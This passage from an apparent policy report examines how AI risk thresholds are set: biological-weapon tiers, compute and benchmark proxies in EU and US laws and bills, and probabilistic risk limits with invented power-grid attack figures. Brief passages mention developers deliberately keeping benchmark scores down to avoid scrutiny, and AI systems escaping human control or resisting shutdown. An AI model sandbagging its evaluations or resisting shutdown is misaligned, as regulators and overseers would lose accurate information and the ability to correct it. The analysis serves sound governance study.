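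Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons, a level it calls CB-1, but judged that the model fell short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

That last admission makes the threshold's wording important. In May 2026, shortly before it published this assessment, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for novel weapons to follow "the threat model of concern" more closely. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts. A model could also help in other ways, such as by making a team that already has such an expert work twice as fast. If the threshold were significant help to well-resourced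 groups, Mythos 5 would seem to cross it, based on Anthropic's own description.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a later model, Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company depends on tests that take a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers know, Anthropic last introduced an automated test for the upper threshold in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8. Automated tests are easier to repeat for each new model, but it is hard to see how such a test could show that a team no longer needs its best scientist. OpenAI's announcement of a Critical model in September 2026 concerned cybersecurity, not biology.

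### Autonomous weapons and use by states

The Delphi study's category of weapons and cyberattacks includes lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. None of the four companies in the first table has a separate threshold for them, or for conventional weapons such as missiles and explosives. Anthropic comes closest with a threshold for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development, but it currently tests only for the automation of AI research.

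Raman and colleagues would go further and treat a model as intolerable if people could use it to develop offensive autonomous weapons, because they worry about unintended casualties and breaches of humanitarian law. As written, their threshold is too broad, because any good coding model could help write software for a drone. It would need to specify how much help counts and who receives it, as the better biological thresholds do.

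States also appear in these frameworks mainly as possible thieves of a model's weights, and rarely as its users. OpenAI describes the danger at its High level as terrorism by non-state actors, and Google DeepMind's thresholds concern people with low to medium resources. Anthropic's recommendations for models that automate research do cover users backed by "top-tier states", but they are meant for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow them on its own.

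There is a good case for including autonomous weapons in the most restricted tier. They could let a few people direct an attack that would otherwise take hundreds of soldiers, much as automated hacking removes the need for a large team. They would also remove a check on governments, because they can be built to obey orders that soldiers might refuse, such as firing on civilians. A scale meant to rank models by the worst harm they could cause should include harms caused by governments.

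The case for leaving these weapons to the law of war starts with their many lawful uses. Countries may use conventional weapons to defend themselves, provided that they distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, whereas almost every country has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. A developer that refuses to help build biological or chemical weapons therefore turns away hardly any legitimate customers. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether new weapons are lawful. Whether an autonomous weapon complies with the law of war depends on its sensors, its orders and where an army uses it, and testing a language model would reveal little about any of these.

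But the law of war applies only to armed conflict, so it does not cover a government that turns such weapons on peaceful protesters. Human rights law does cover this, but a government that breaks it often controls the courts. Terrorists ignore these rules, and some countries, including the United States, have not joined the 1977 agreement. States that do review their weapons seldom publish the results.

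It is better to treat governments and private groups separately. The danger from governments depends mostly on how they use a model, so contracts and laws that limit particular uses are more suitable than a capability tier that would restrict every customer. A capability threshold makes sense for private groups because, as in biology, a model might supply skills they lack. Companies could set the threshold at the point where a model would let a small group without weapons engineers build autonomous weapons able to kill hundreds of people, and test for it with a harmless stand-in task.

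## Training compute and test scores as stand-ins for danger

A developer can't test a model for dangerous capabilities until the model exists. Legislators want companies to know before then whether a law applies to them, and they want a rule that courts can apply without experts in fields such as virology. Many therefore use proxies, which are quantities that tend to rise with danger but are easier to measure. The usual ones are the amount of computation used to train a model and the model's scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks.

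*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the case for basing rules on training compute. More compute generally produces a more capable model. A developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts, so it knows in advance which rules will apply, and a regulator can check the amount afterwards. The main weakness, according to the paper, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk legislators care about.

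### How to estimate training compute

For a standard language model, engineers use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the hardware performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

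Two models that Meta released in 2024 fall on opposite sides of 10^25 FLOP, the line in the EU's AI Act:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only that fraction. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 30 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting every parameter would give 9 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

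A model's training compute is hard to dispute only if the regulator can see the developer's records, because outsiders have to guess the figure. In 2024, commentators on a California bill disagreed about how far its threshold of 10^26 FLOP was above existing models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* put it at ten or more times the compute of any model then deployed. The Dispatch, a news site, gave estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, which would make the threshold only twice the larger of the two.

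### The lines in law

| Rule | Compute line | What follows for a model above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that it poses systemic risk | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning | A transparency report, and a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
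| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP, with an extra clause for distilled models | Similar duties | Due on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has a similar law due to take effect on the same day as New York's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the main difference between the California and New York definitions is that California counts all the compute that goes into a model, including later modifications, while New York also covers smaller models that developers derive from large ones.

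By The Dispatch's estimate, GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold and well below the American ones. Crossing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is enough to bring a model under the stricter rules, but the European Commission can also designate a model below it, taking into account its parameters, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The executive order's interim definition, by contrast, used compute alone. Drafters of the EU's code of practice, writing on artificialintelligenceact.eu, expected their safety chapter to apply to between five and 15 companies, but thought that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover more.

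California requires little more than a high-level transparency report from a developer that meets only the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The fuller duties apply to developers that also meet the revenue threshold. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates that five to eight companies are large enough.

### A bill with four tiers

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wanted proxies to do much more. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy (2024) published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, as a draft for Congress. It would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems into four tiers:

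| Tier | Which systems belong in it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low-concern | At first, those with less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | No restrictions |
| Medium-concern | At first, those with 10^24 FLOP or more that do not meet the criteria for a higher tier | Registration before training, then monthly tests |
| High-concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities at or near the frontier | Separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights, and deployment |
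| Extremely high-concern | The agency would decide within 12 months | The agency would set conditions for deployment within 30 months |

The first threshold is low. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released later that month for anyone to download, took about six times that much compute to train. A company planning a medium-concern system would have to register the training run's maximum compute, purpose and location.

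Under the bill, compute would determine which models to watch, and the monthly tests would then catch any that became more capable than expected from their compute. The bill listed a set of benchmarks, and a score of 80% on any one of them would make a system high-concern, so it would need a permit. If a model scored 74% in May and 81% in June, its developer would have to report the result and stop training.

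The bill left its top tier undefined and gave the agency only a list of factors to consider, such as whether a system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether there is a mathematical proof that it is "robustly aligned", and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to replicate on its own. In *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading of the bill, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a system dangerous enough for this tier would fail nearly all of these tests. He reasons that if a system really couldn't help with weapons, replicate or speed up dangerous research, the agency would presumably have put it in the wrong tier. He concludes that the tier amounts to a ban on deployment until safety techniques improve. He accepts such a ban but objects to leaving its threshold undefined, because the agency could set it far too high or far too low.

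Mowshowitz called the bill serious and thoughtful, but he had other objections. He thought a threshold of 10^24 FLOP was too low. He also noticed that the agency would have to review its high-concern thresholds every year and tighten them if they were inadequate, but would have no duty to check whether they were still necessary or to relax them.

His most damaging objection is that developers would have little idea whether they would get a permit. The agency would score each application on factors that included the applicant's reputation and its ability to forecast a model's capabilities, but the bill did not specify a passing score. A developer could spend heavily on a system without knowing what would get it approved. That uncertainty would lose much of the benefit of a compute threshold, which lets a company know exactly when it needs a permit.

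A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) rewrote the bill as the Responsible AI Act, which would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and those that make narrow AI with limited applications. At $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, roughly the lowest price in 2024, $1 billion would buy a developer 10^27 FLOP for one model, a thousand times the old bill's first threshold. Independent auditors would have to confirm that a system's safeguards were adequate before the government issued a deployment permit. Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, describes the new version as friendlier to Republicans, with more work for private auditors and less for bureaucrats.

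The rewrite addresses the complaint about the low threshold but only partly addresses the one about discretion, because a federal office would still review the audits and could demand further safeguards. That office could also update the bill's technical thresholds as algorithms improve.

### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has tried several designs. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) put compute lines beside descriptions of harm, with 10^26 FLOP at the level of major harm. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute proposed a scale that mostly ignores compute. It counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree:

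- autonomy, the ability to carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight
- generality, a wide range of uses, including tasks that nobody trained the system to do
- intelligence, performance at the level of human experts

| Tier | What puts a system there | Condition for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | None |
| 1 | One | Safety audits by national authorities |
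| 2 | Two | An approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set limit |
| 3 | All three | Formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications |
| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or more than 10^20 FLOP per second at run time | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The institute puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in tier 1 because it outperforms any human but only at one task. OpenAI's early model GPT-3 is also in tier 1 because it could attempt almost anything but did much of it badly. The later o3 model is in tier 2 because it combined generality with expert-level reasoning.

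The idea behind the count is that a system with all three properties could replace people and escape their control. The count makes sense for that danger but works less well for weapons. A narrow program that designed toxins better than any chemist would be in tier 1 and need only an audit, while a general chatbot with expert knowledge of tax law could be in tier 2.

A general-purpose model that meets OpenAI's Critical definition for cybersecurity can work at an expert's level without human help, so it has all three properties. Under tier 3, its developer would have to prove mathematically that the model would never resist being turned off, and nobody can do that for a large neural network. The institute suggests that AI systems could instead write ordinary code that a computer can verify. Until that works for general-purpose systems, tier 3 in practice also bans models like this one.

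### Where the numbers mislead

Training compute doesn't include the computation used to run a model after training. Many models now get better results on hard problems by writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and a thousand times as much to reason through a million. A user who pays for the longer run may get a much more capable system with the same training compute. California's statute, in the copy published by Counsel Stack, counts the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach such reasoning, but not the computation that users pay for later.

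The Future of Life Institute's cap on run-time compute is meant to fill this gap, but it doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each copy of a model or to all copies together. If it covers all copies, a company serving a 100-billion-parameter model would reach the limit of 10^20 FLOP per second at 500 million tokens per second, even if its customers were only writing emails.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, also makes compute a less reliable measure of ability. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens generated by a leading model. The training takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have made the model low-concern under the 2024 bill even if it had learned much of the larger model's skill at hacking. New York's distillation clause addresses this, but to apply it, a regulator would have to find out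 where the training data came from.

Specialised models can be dangerous with even less compute. The executive order therefore set its compute threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one. The Center for AI Policy's bills, by contrast, are more lenient towards specialised tools. The 2024 version offered a two-page fast-track application for tools such as weather forecasters and image generators, and the 2025 version exempts narrow AI altogether. Mowshowitz objects that a fast track should depend on what a system can do rather than on the purpose its developer declares. A model for designing proteins, for example, has a narrow purpose but might also help someone design a toxin.

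Even for large general models, a fixed line becomes outdated as new designs make training more efficient. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that, for this reason, definitions based on compute may not last. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability level halves every year (an invented rate). Matching a 2024 model that took 10^26 FLOP would then take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2028, which is below even the EU's line.

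California tried to solve this problem in SB 1047, the 2024 bill that preceded SB 53. An early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The Foundation for American Innovation objected that regulators would decide what counted as "similar" performance, making the threshold less clear. Legislators dropped the clause and added a condition that training must cost more than $100 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, the dropped clause would have extended the bill to powerful models that needed little compute, while the cost condition would have exempted more and more large models as computing became cheaper. The governor vetoed the bill.

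Regulators can update a numerical threshold, but US agencies are slow. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates that an agency takes between six months and more than four years to issue a rule. The Food and Drug Administration averages three and a half years. At the invented rate above, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 11 over those three and a half years. Congress can allow a faster process, as the Center for AI Policy's bill would have done.

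Test scores avoid some of these problems because they measure the finished model, however its developer made it. But a cut-off score also becomes outdated once every leading model passes it, because it no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reports that Google claimed 90.0% for a version of Gemini on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and that Meta claimed about 82% for a Llama model. Both models would have exceeded an 80% cut-off, although neither score shows whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

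Leaked questions also raise scores. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model can work out 70% of them. If 400 of the questions leak into its training data with their answers and it memorizes them all, it will also get right the 120 of those it would otherwise have missed. Its score rises to 82%, enough to make it high-concern under the 2024 bill, though it is no more capable than before.

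A developer that wanted to avoid a permit would have an incentive to keep its scores down. The bill made it a misdemeanour to sabotage a benchmark score to escape scrutiny. Mowshowitz thought it should be a felony, since it amounts to lying on an application.

### Choosing which models to examine

How much these errors matter depends on what a law requires of models above the threshold. If a harmless model crosses California's threshold, its developer has to publish a report. If the same threshold put models in a top tier that was banned, the public would lose a useful product, while a distilled model with real hacking skill could stay on sale. The evidence therefore supports using proxies to decide which models to examine.

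A filter should place little burden on developers and be hard to evade, which favours a low compute threshold combined with other triggers. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* recommends several thresholds, any one of which would bring a system under additional scrutiny. The EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold works this way, as do the executive order's lower threshold for biology and New York's clause on distillation. A low threshold is reasonable if crossing it leads only to a single round of tests, but repeating them every month, as the 2024 bill required, would have heavily burdened the developer of a model like Llama 3 70B.

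*The Frontier Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define the models it covers, but its most serious step, referring a model to the government, would depend on an independent verifier's finding of risk rather than on compute. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), very large developers would have to hire a licensed independent verifier with continuing access to their records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the government.

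The Future of Life Institute's ban above 10^27 FLOP is easier to justify than the errors above suggest, because it addresses the risk of losing control of systems larger than any that people know how to manage. If a training run might produce a system that its developer cannot control, a test at the end comes too late, and compute is one of the few things a government can limit beforehand. This argument does not apply to cyberattacks and weapons. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can contain completely different information about viruses or software flaws, so a regulator has to test the model for those dangers.

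## Thresholds stated as probabilities of harm

Legislators use training compute and test scores to guess the chance that a model will lead to serious harm. A risk threshold limits that chance directly. It is usually a rule that a model must not raise the chance of a harm of size X by more than Y. A government might decide, for example, that no model may add more than five percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion.

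*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI, argues that this is the most principled kind of threshold, because it concerns the harm itself. Its weakness is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. The paper therefore recommends three steps:

1. Set risk thresholds.
2. Use them to help choose capability thresholds, by working out which abilities would make the risk too high.
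3. Decide mainly by the capability thresholds, because testers can measure abilities more reliably than risks.

Risk estimates would still have some direct influence. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, even if the model was below every capability threshold.

One advantage of this approach is that it lets a company compare thresholds for different kinds of risk. A company that describes dangerous abilities separately for hacking and biology cannot tell whether its two thresholds allow the same amount of harm unless it converts both into a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars.

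### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have used numerical limits for decades. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, a hypothetical fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one such failure about every 20 years.

Britain's nuclear industry uses two limits for the yearly chance that a plant will kill a member of the public. A chance above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a chance below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. This rule gives operators a reason to keep improving after they have met the upper limit, though critics find it vague.

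Some regulators based their limits on risks people already accept, such as those of driving, and a few compared costs with benefits, but most seem to have copied another industry or country. Many now limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. An AI regulator could therefore justify almost any number in that range by choosing which industry to copy.

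Some regulators are especially strict about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly chance of 10^-5 ÷ N²:

| Deaths | Highest permitted chance per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

The same formula would limit the chance of an engineered pandemic that killed a million people to one in a quadrillion per year. Nobody could show that an AI model met such a limit. A society that wants to be this cautious about the largest catastrophes would need some other means, such as a ban on certain capabilities.

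A limit also has to specify which harms it covers and over what period. Twelve months would fit a company's business cycle, but a group might need several years to develop a biological weapon. The number of scenarios also matters when each has its own limit. US regulators used to limit three dangers of a rocket launch separately, each to 30 in a million, and later replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI regulator allowed a rise of five percentage points in the probability of each of ten independent scenarios, the chance that at least one happened could reach 40%.

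### Risk matrices

Safety engineers often use a risk matrix to turn estimates into tiers. Each row is a range of likelihoods, each column is a range of severities, and the cell where they meet gives the tier. The matrix below uses the tier names from Caputo and colleagues with invented figures:

| Chance per year | Loss of $10 million to $100 million | $100 million to $1 billion | $1 billion to $10 billion | Over $10 billion |
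|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Risky | Dangerous | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 1% to 10% | Acceptable | Risky | Dangerous | Unacceptable |
| 0.1% to 1% | Acceptable | Acceptable | Risky | Dangerous |
| Under 0.1% | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Risky |

A matrix is easy to read, but each cell covers a wide range of risks, so a risk can grow a great deal without changing tier. For example, a 1% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million a year, and a 10% chance of losing $10 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. Both are in the same "dangerous" cell, although the second cost is 100 times as large.

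### A power-grid attack in numbers

The criminal groups in the earlier example want to black out a region long enough to cause more than $1 billion in losses. All the figures in this example are invented. A group has to complete four steps in a row, and each percentage in the table is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

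| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the utility's office computers | 50% | 50% |
| Reach the systems that control the grid | 10% | 10% |
| Cut the power | 20% | 50% |
| Keep it off for days | 10% | 20% |
| All four | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The model helps only with the last two steps, where the group lacks expertise, but this makes success five times as likely.

The risk to the public also depends on how many groups try. Suppose 20 groups can attempt the attack each year without the model, and 100 could with it. If each of n groups has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

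| Situation | Calculation | Chance of at least one blackout per year | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 − 0.999^20 | 2.0% | |
| All 100 groups have the model | 1 − 0.995^100 | 39.4% | 37.4 points |
| Safeguards keep it from 90 groups | 1 − (0.995^10 × 0.999^18) | 6.6% | 4.6 points |
| Same safeguards, but groups with the model succeed 1% of the time | 1 − (0.99^10 × 0.999^18) | 11.2% | 9.2 points |

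In the third row, 10 groups get past the safeguards. Of the 90 that don't, 18 can still attack without the model, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and the other 72 give up.

If the permitted rise is five points, the developer may release the model with these safeguards. But small changes in the estimates would reverse this result. The release would break the limit if the overall chance of success for groups with the model were above about 0.54%, and that chance would be 1% if they could keep the power off 40% of the time instead of 20%. One more group getting past the safeguards would also break the limit, if that group could not have attacked without the model.

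These totals assume that the attacks are independent, so that one group's success or failure does not change another's chances.

The matrix would rate a blackout costing between $1 billion and $10 billion as "dangerous" both before and after the release, because 2.0% and 6.6% are both between 1% and 10%. The rating would stay the same even though the blackout had become more than three times as likely. For harms that already happen without AI, limiting the increase in probability is therefore better than relying on the tier of the total.

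In the same example, the risk threshold can help set a capability threshold. If the model helped only the 20 existing groups, each group's chance of success could rise from 0.1% to about 0.36% before the total rose by five percentage points. If the model instead brought in 80 new groups that were no better than the existing ones, the total would reach 9.5% and exceed the limit. With these figures, designers should pay most attention to whether a model lets new groups attempt the attack.

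### Where the probabilities come from

Analysts use historical records where they have them and otherwise ask experts, usually for a range as well as a best guess. They can also combine an expert's estimate with data. Suppose an expert thinks a step succeeds 10% of the time, and the analysts count this opinion as two successes in 20 attempts. Testers then run the step 30 times and succeed five times. The combined estimate is seven successes in 50, or 14%. The expert's opinion affects the estimate less as testers run more trials.

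Some influences affect several steps at once, which makes simply multiplying the steps' probabilities unreliable. Bayesian networks account for this by specifying which variables depend on which. Each variable has a list of possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the variables that influence it. When new evidence changes one probability, software recalculates the others. Analysts can work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes, or change one variable to see how much the final risk depends on it.

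Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The outcome in their sample network is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The variables that affect it include how well the AI model writes and how well the company's filters work.

They assemble evidence for such a network but do not calculate a risk from it. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked on links in automated, personalized emails, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Emails written by human experts did about as well as the automated ones. The same study found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms.

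The connections between variables matter when these figures are combined. Without a filter, 1,000 AI-written emails would get 540 clicks, and 1,000 traditional ones would get 120. A filter that stopped 97.25% of the AI-written emails would let through about 28, which would get 15 clicks, so the company would be safer than it was against traditional phishing without a filter. But this assumes that the most persuasive emails are as easy to detect as the rest. If better writing also helps emails get past the filter, there would be more clicks, and a Bayesian network would need an arrow from writing quality to detection.

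Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to turn a model's test results into probabilities, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products.

### What the cyber risk models estimated

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, goes further and produces estimates. Its nine models calculate the expected yearly loss from a type of attack by combining the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes.

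For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the loss if AI gave attackers no real help. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. They considered two cases, one representing the best AI of October 2025 and the other a future model that could solve all the tasks.

| Attacker | Attack | Effect of the best AI of October 2025 on expected losses |
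|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Largest rise of the nine |
| One to three criminals | Data theft with purchased passwords | Rise |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell | Rise |
| Crime group of about ten | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Rise |
| Crime group of about ten | Ransomware against smaller firms | Rise |
| Crime group of about ten | Ransomware against large firms | Fall |
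| Leading state hackers | Blackout at a smaller electricity utility | Rise |
| Leading state hackers | Blackout at a large electricity utility | Rise |
| Top state hackers | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Fall |

The estimated risk was significantly higher still for a model that could solve every benchmark task. The estimates for the large utility were based on the assumption that the AI of 2025 could not help much with sophisticated attacks but that the stronger model probably could. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI judged able to attack many hardened targets, is probably closer to that stronger model.

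Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. No single factor explained the increases in risk, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. A company that tests only whether a model makes attacks more likely to succeed could therefore miss much of the added risk, which may come from more attackers or more damage per attack.

The two falls are partly a product of the method. Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. According to the simulated responses, the AI of 2025 might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The responses also gave narrower ranges than those used for the world without AI, and narrower ranges can lower an average even when the best guess goes up.

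For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers used a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. In a simplified example, the original estimate is 5 at the lowest, 10 most likely and 75 at the highest, so the average is 20. If a simulated expert then gives 8, 12 and 16, the average falls by 40% to 12, even though the most likely number has risen.

The differences between the human and simulated experts are also worrying. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound, and the human estimates of the rise in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. The human estimates had problems too. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a figure for a world with AI that was a third of the figure without it, and another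 gave the same answer however capable the model was. Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Their risk models also leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get around every safeguard. The work is useful for finding which assumptions matter and which tests are missing, such as a good benchmark of AI's ability to deceive people, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether an AI model has raised a risk by four points or six.

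### Objections to risk thresholds

The most serious objection is that data on rare events is scarce. In the power-grid example, the developer needs to know whether groups with the model succeed 0.5% or 1% of the time. If testers simulated the entire attack 300 times and the true success rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance that every attempt failed. Even if this expensive test produced no successes, it would barely rule out 1%.

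Supporters reply that testers can measure each step separately, since the steps succeed more often than the whole attack. This helps, but not enough to settle a close case. If testers tried the last step 100 times and succeeded 20 times, the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 28%. Even if the other three figures were exactly right, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would then be between 0.3% and 0.7%, a range that includes the example's limit of 0.54%.

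Critics also object to false precision, because a figure such as 6.6% looks like a measurement even if it came from a series of guesses. Publishing a range would be more honest. Murray and colleagues argue that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, which words such as "significant" do not. That is a good reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate enough to base a release decision on. Groups of experts can give very different estimates for extreme outcomes, as the Delphi panel and the forecasting tournaments did.

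The uncertainty also lets companies choose convenient numbers. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different assessor about each step, so that nobody can aim for a particular total. This would not protect against a bias that all the assessors share. If four assessors each reduced their figure by 30%, the final estimate would fall by about three-quarters. A regulator would need to check the estimates or make its own.

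If the attacks are not independent, the kind of risk can change. Suppose all 100 groups use the model to find the same hidden flaw, each group attacks a different utility, and the flaw works either everywhere or nowhere. If it has a 0.5% chance of working, the yearly chance of at least one blackout is 0.5%, compared with 39.4% for independent attacks. Both cases have an expected 0.5 blackouts per year, but if the shared flaw works, all 100 blackouts happen together, for a total loss of at least $100 billion.

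Under a limit on the chance of a $1 billion attack, the shared flaw would look like the safer situation. This is a strong reason to set limits at several levels of severity, as many regulators do for deaths. Bayesian networks can represent a shared cause like this, but only if someone thinks to include it.

### Safety margins and scenario tiers

Caputo and colleagues accept that estimates will always contain errors, so they recommend safety margins that put a model near a threshold into the higher tier. The margin should be wider where measurement is less reliable. It should also be wider at higher tiers, where a mistake would do more harm, and developers should need stronger evidence to reduce it.

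In the power-grid example, suppose that past estimates have been wrong by up to a factor of two. To be sure of staying under five points, a developer would have to aim for an estimated rise of no more than 2.5. The estimate of 4.6 points would then be too high, and the developer would have to keep the model from about 95 of the 100 groups instead of 90. If estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, as the gap between human and simulated experts suggests, the target would be half a point. A margin that wide could rule out nearly every capable model, so better measurement would help both developers and the public.

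For risks that nobody can sensibly quantify, Caputo and colleagues suggest defining tiers by scenario, with the complete scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it as the lower ones. For the power grid, the top tier might be a blackout that lasts for days, and the tier below might be a break-in that causes a brief local outage. This avoids invented percentages while keeping the focus on the harm. But a scenario does not show how likely the harm is, so a company could put a remote possibility and a probable one in the same tier.

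The approach of Koessler and colleagues seems right for now. Numerical estimates are good enough to show that a capability threshold is far too lax, for example when a model would raise the risk by 37 percentage points against a limit of five, but they are too imprecise to distinguish an increase of 4.6 points from one of 5.1.

### How far companies have gone

Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Little had changed by December 2025, when researchers rated the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and one of the most common failings was the lack of a numerical risk tolerance.

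Several companies and legislatures have nevertheless set thresholds that quantify the severity of harm but not its likelihood. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives rough figures for deaths and financial damage, and California's law gives exact ones. For likelihood, OpenAI refers to a "meaningful" risk and California to a "material" one. Either word could mean one chance in ten or one in 10,000. At California's minimum of $1 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $100 million in the first case and $100,000 in the second.

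## Testing whether a model has crossed the line

Because risk estimates are still so rough, developers place a model in a tier mainly by testing what it can do. They usually start with automated tests, which are easy to repeat on every new version. If a model scores high, specialists study it more closely, often by giving it real tasks. Someone then compares all the evidence with the written threshold and decides whether the model meets it.

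### From a score to a tier

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a biology test with a preset threshold score. The model has to find out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. Twelve biologists with PhDs took the same test, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold for High at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%.

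OpenAI used four prediction tasks to test whether a model had reached its Critical threshold in biology. Three of them rely on unpublished laboratory results, so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

| What the model had to predict | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
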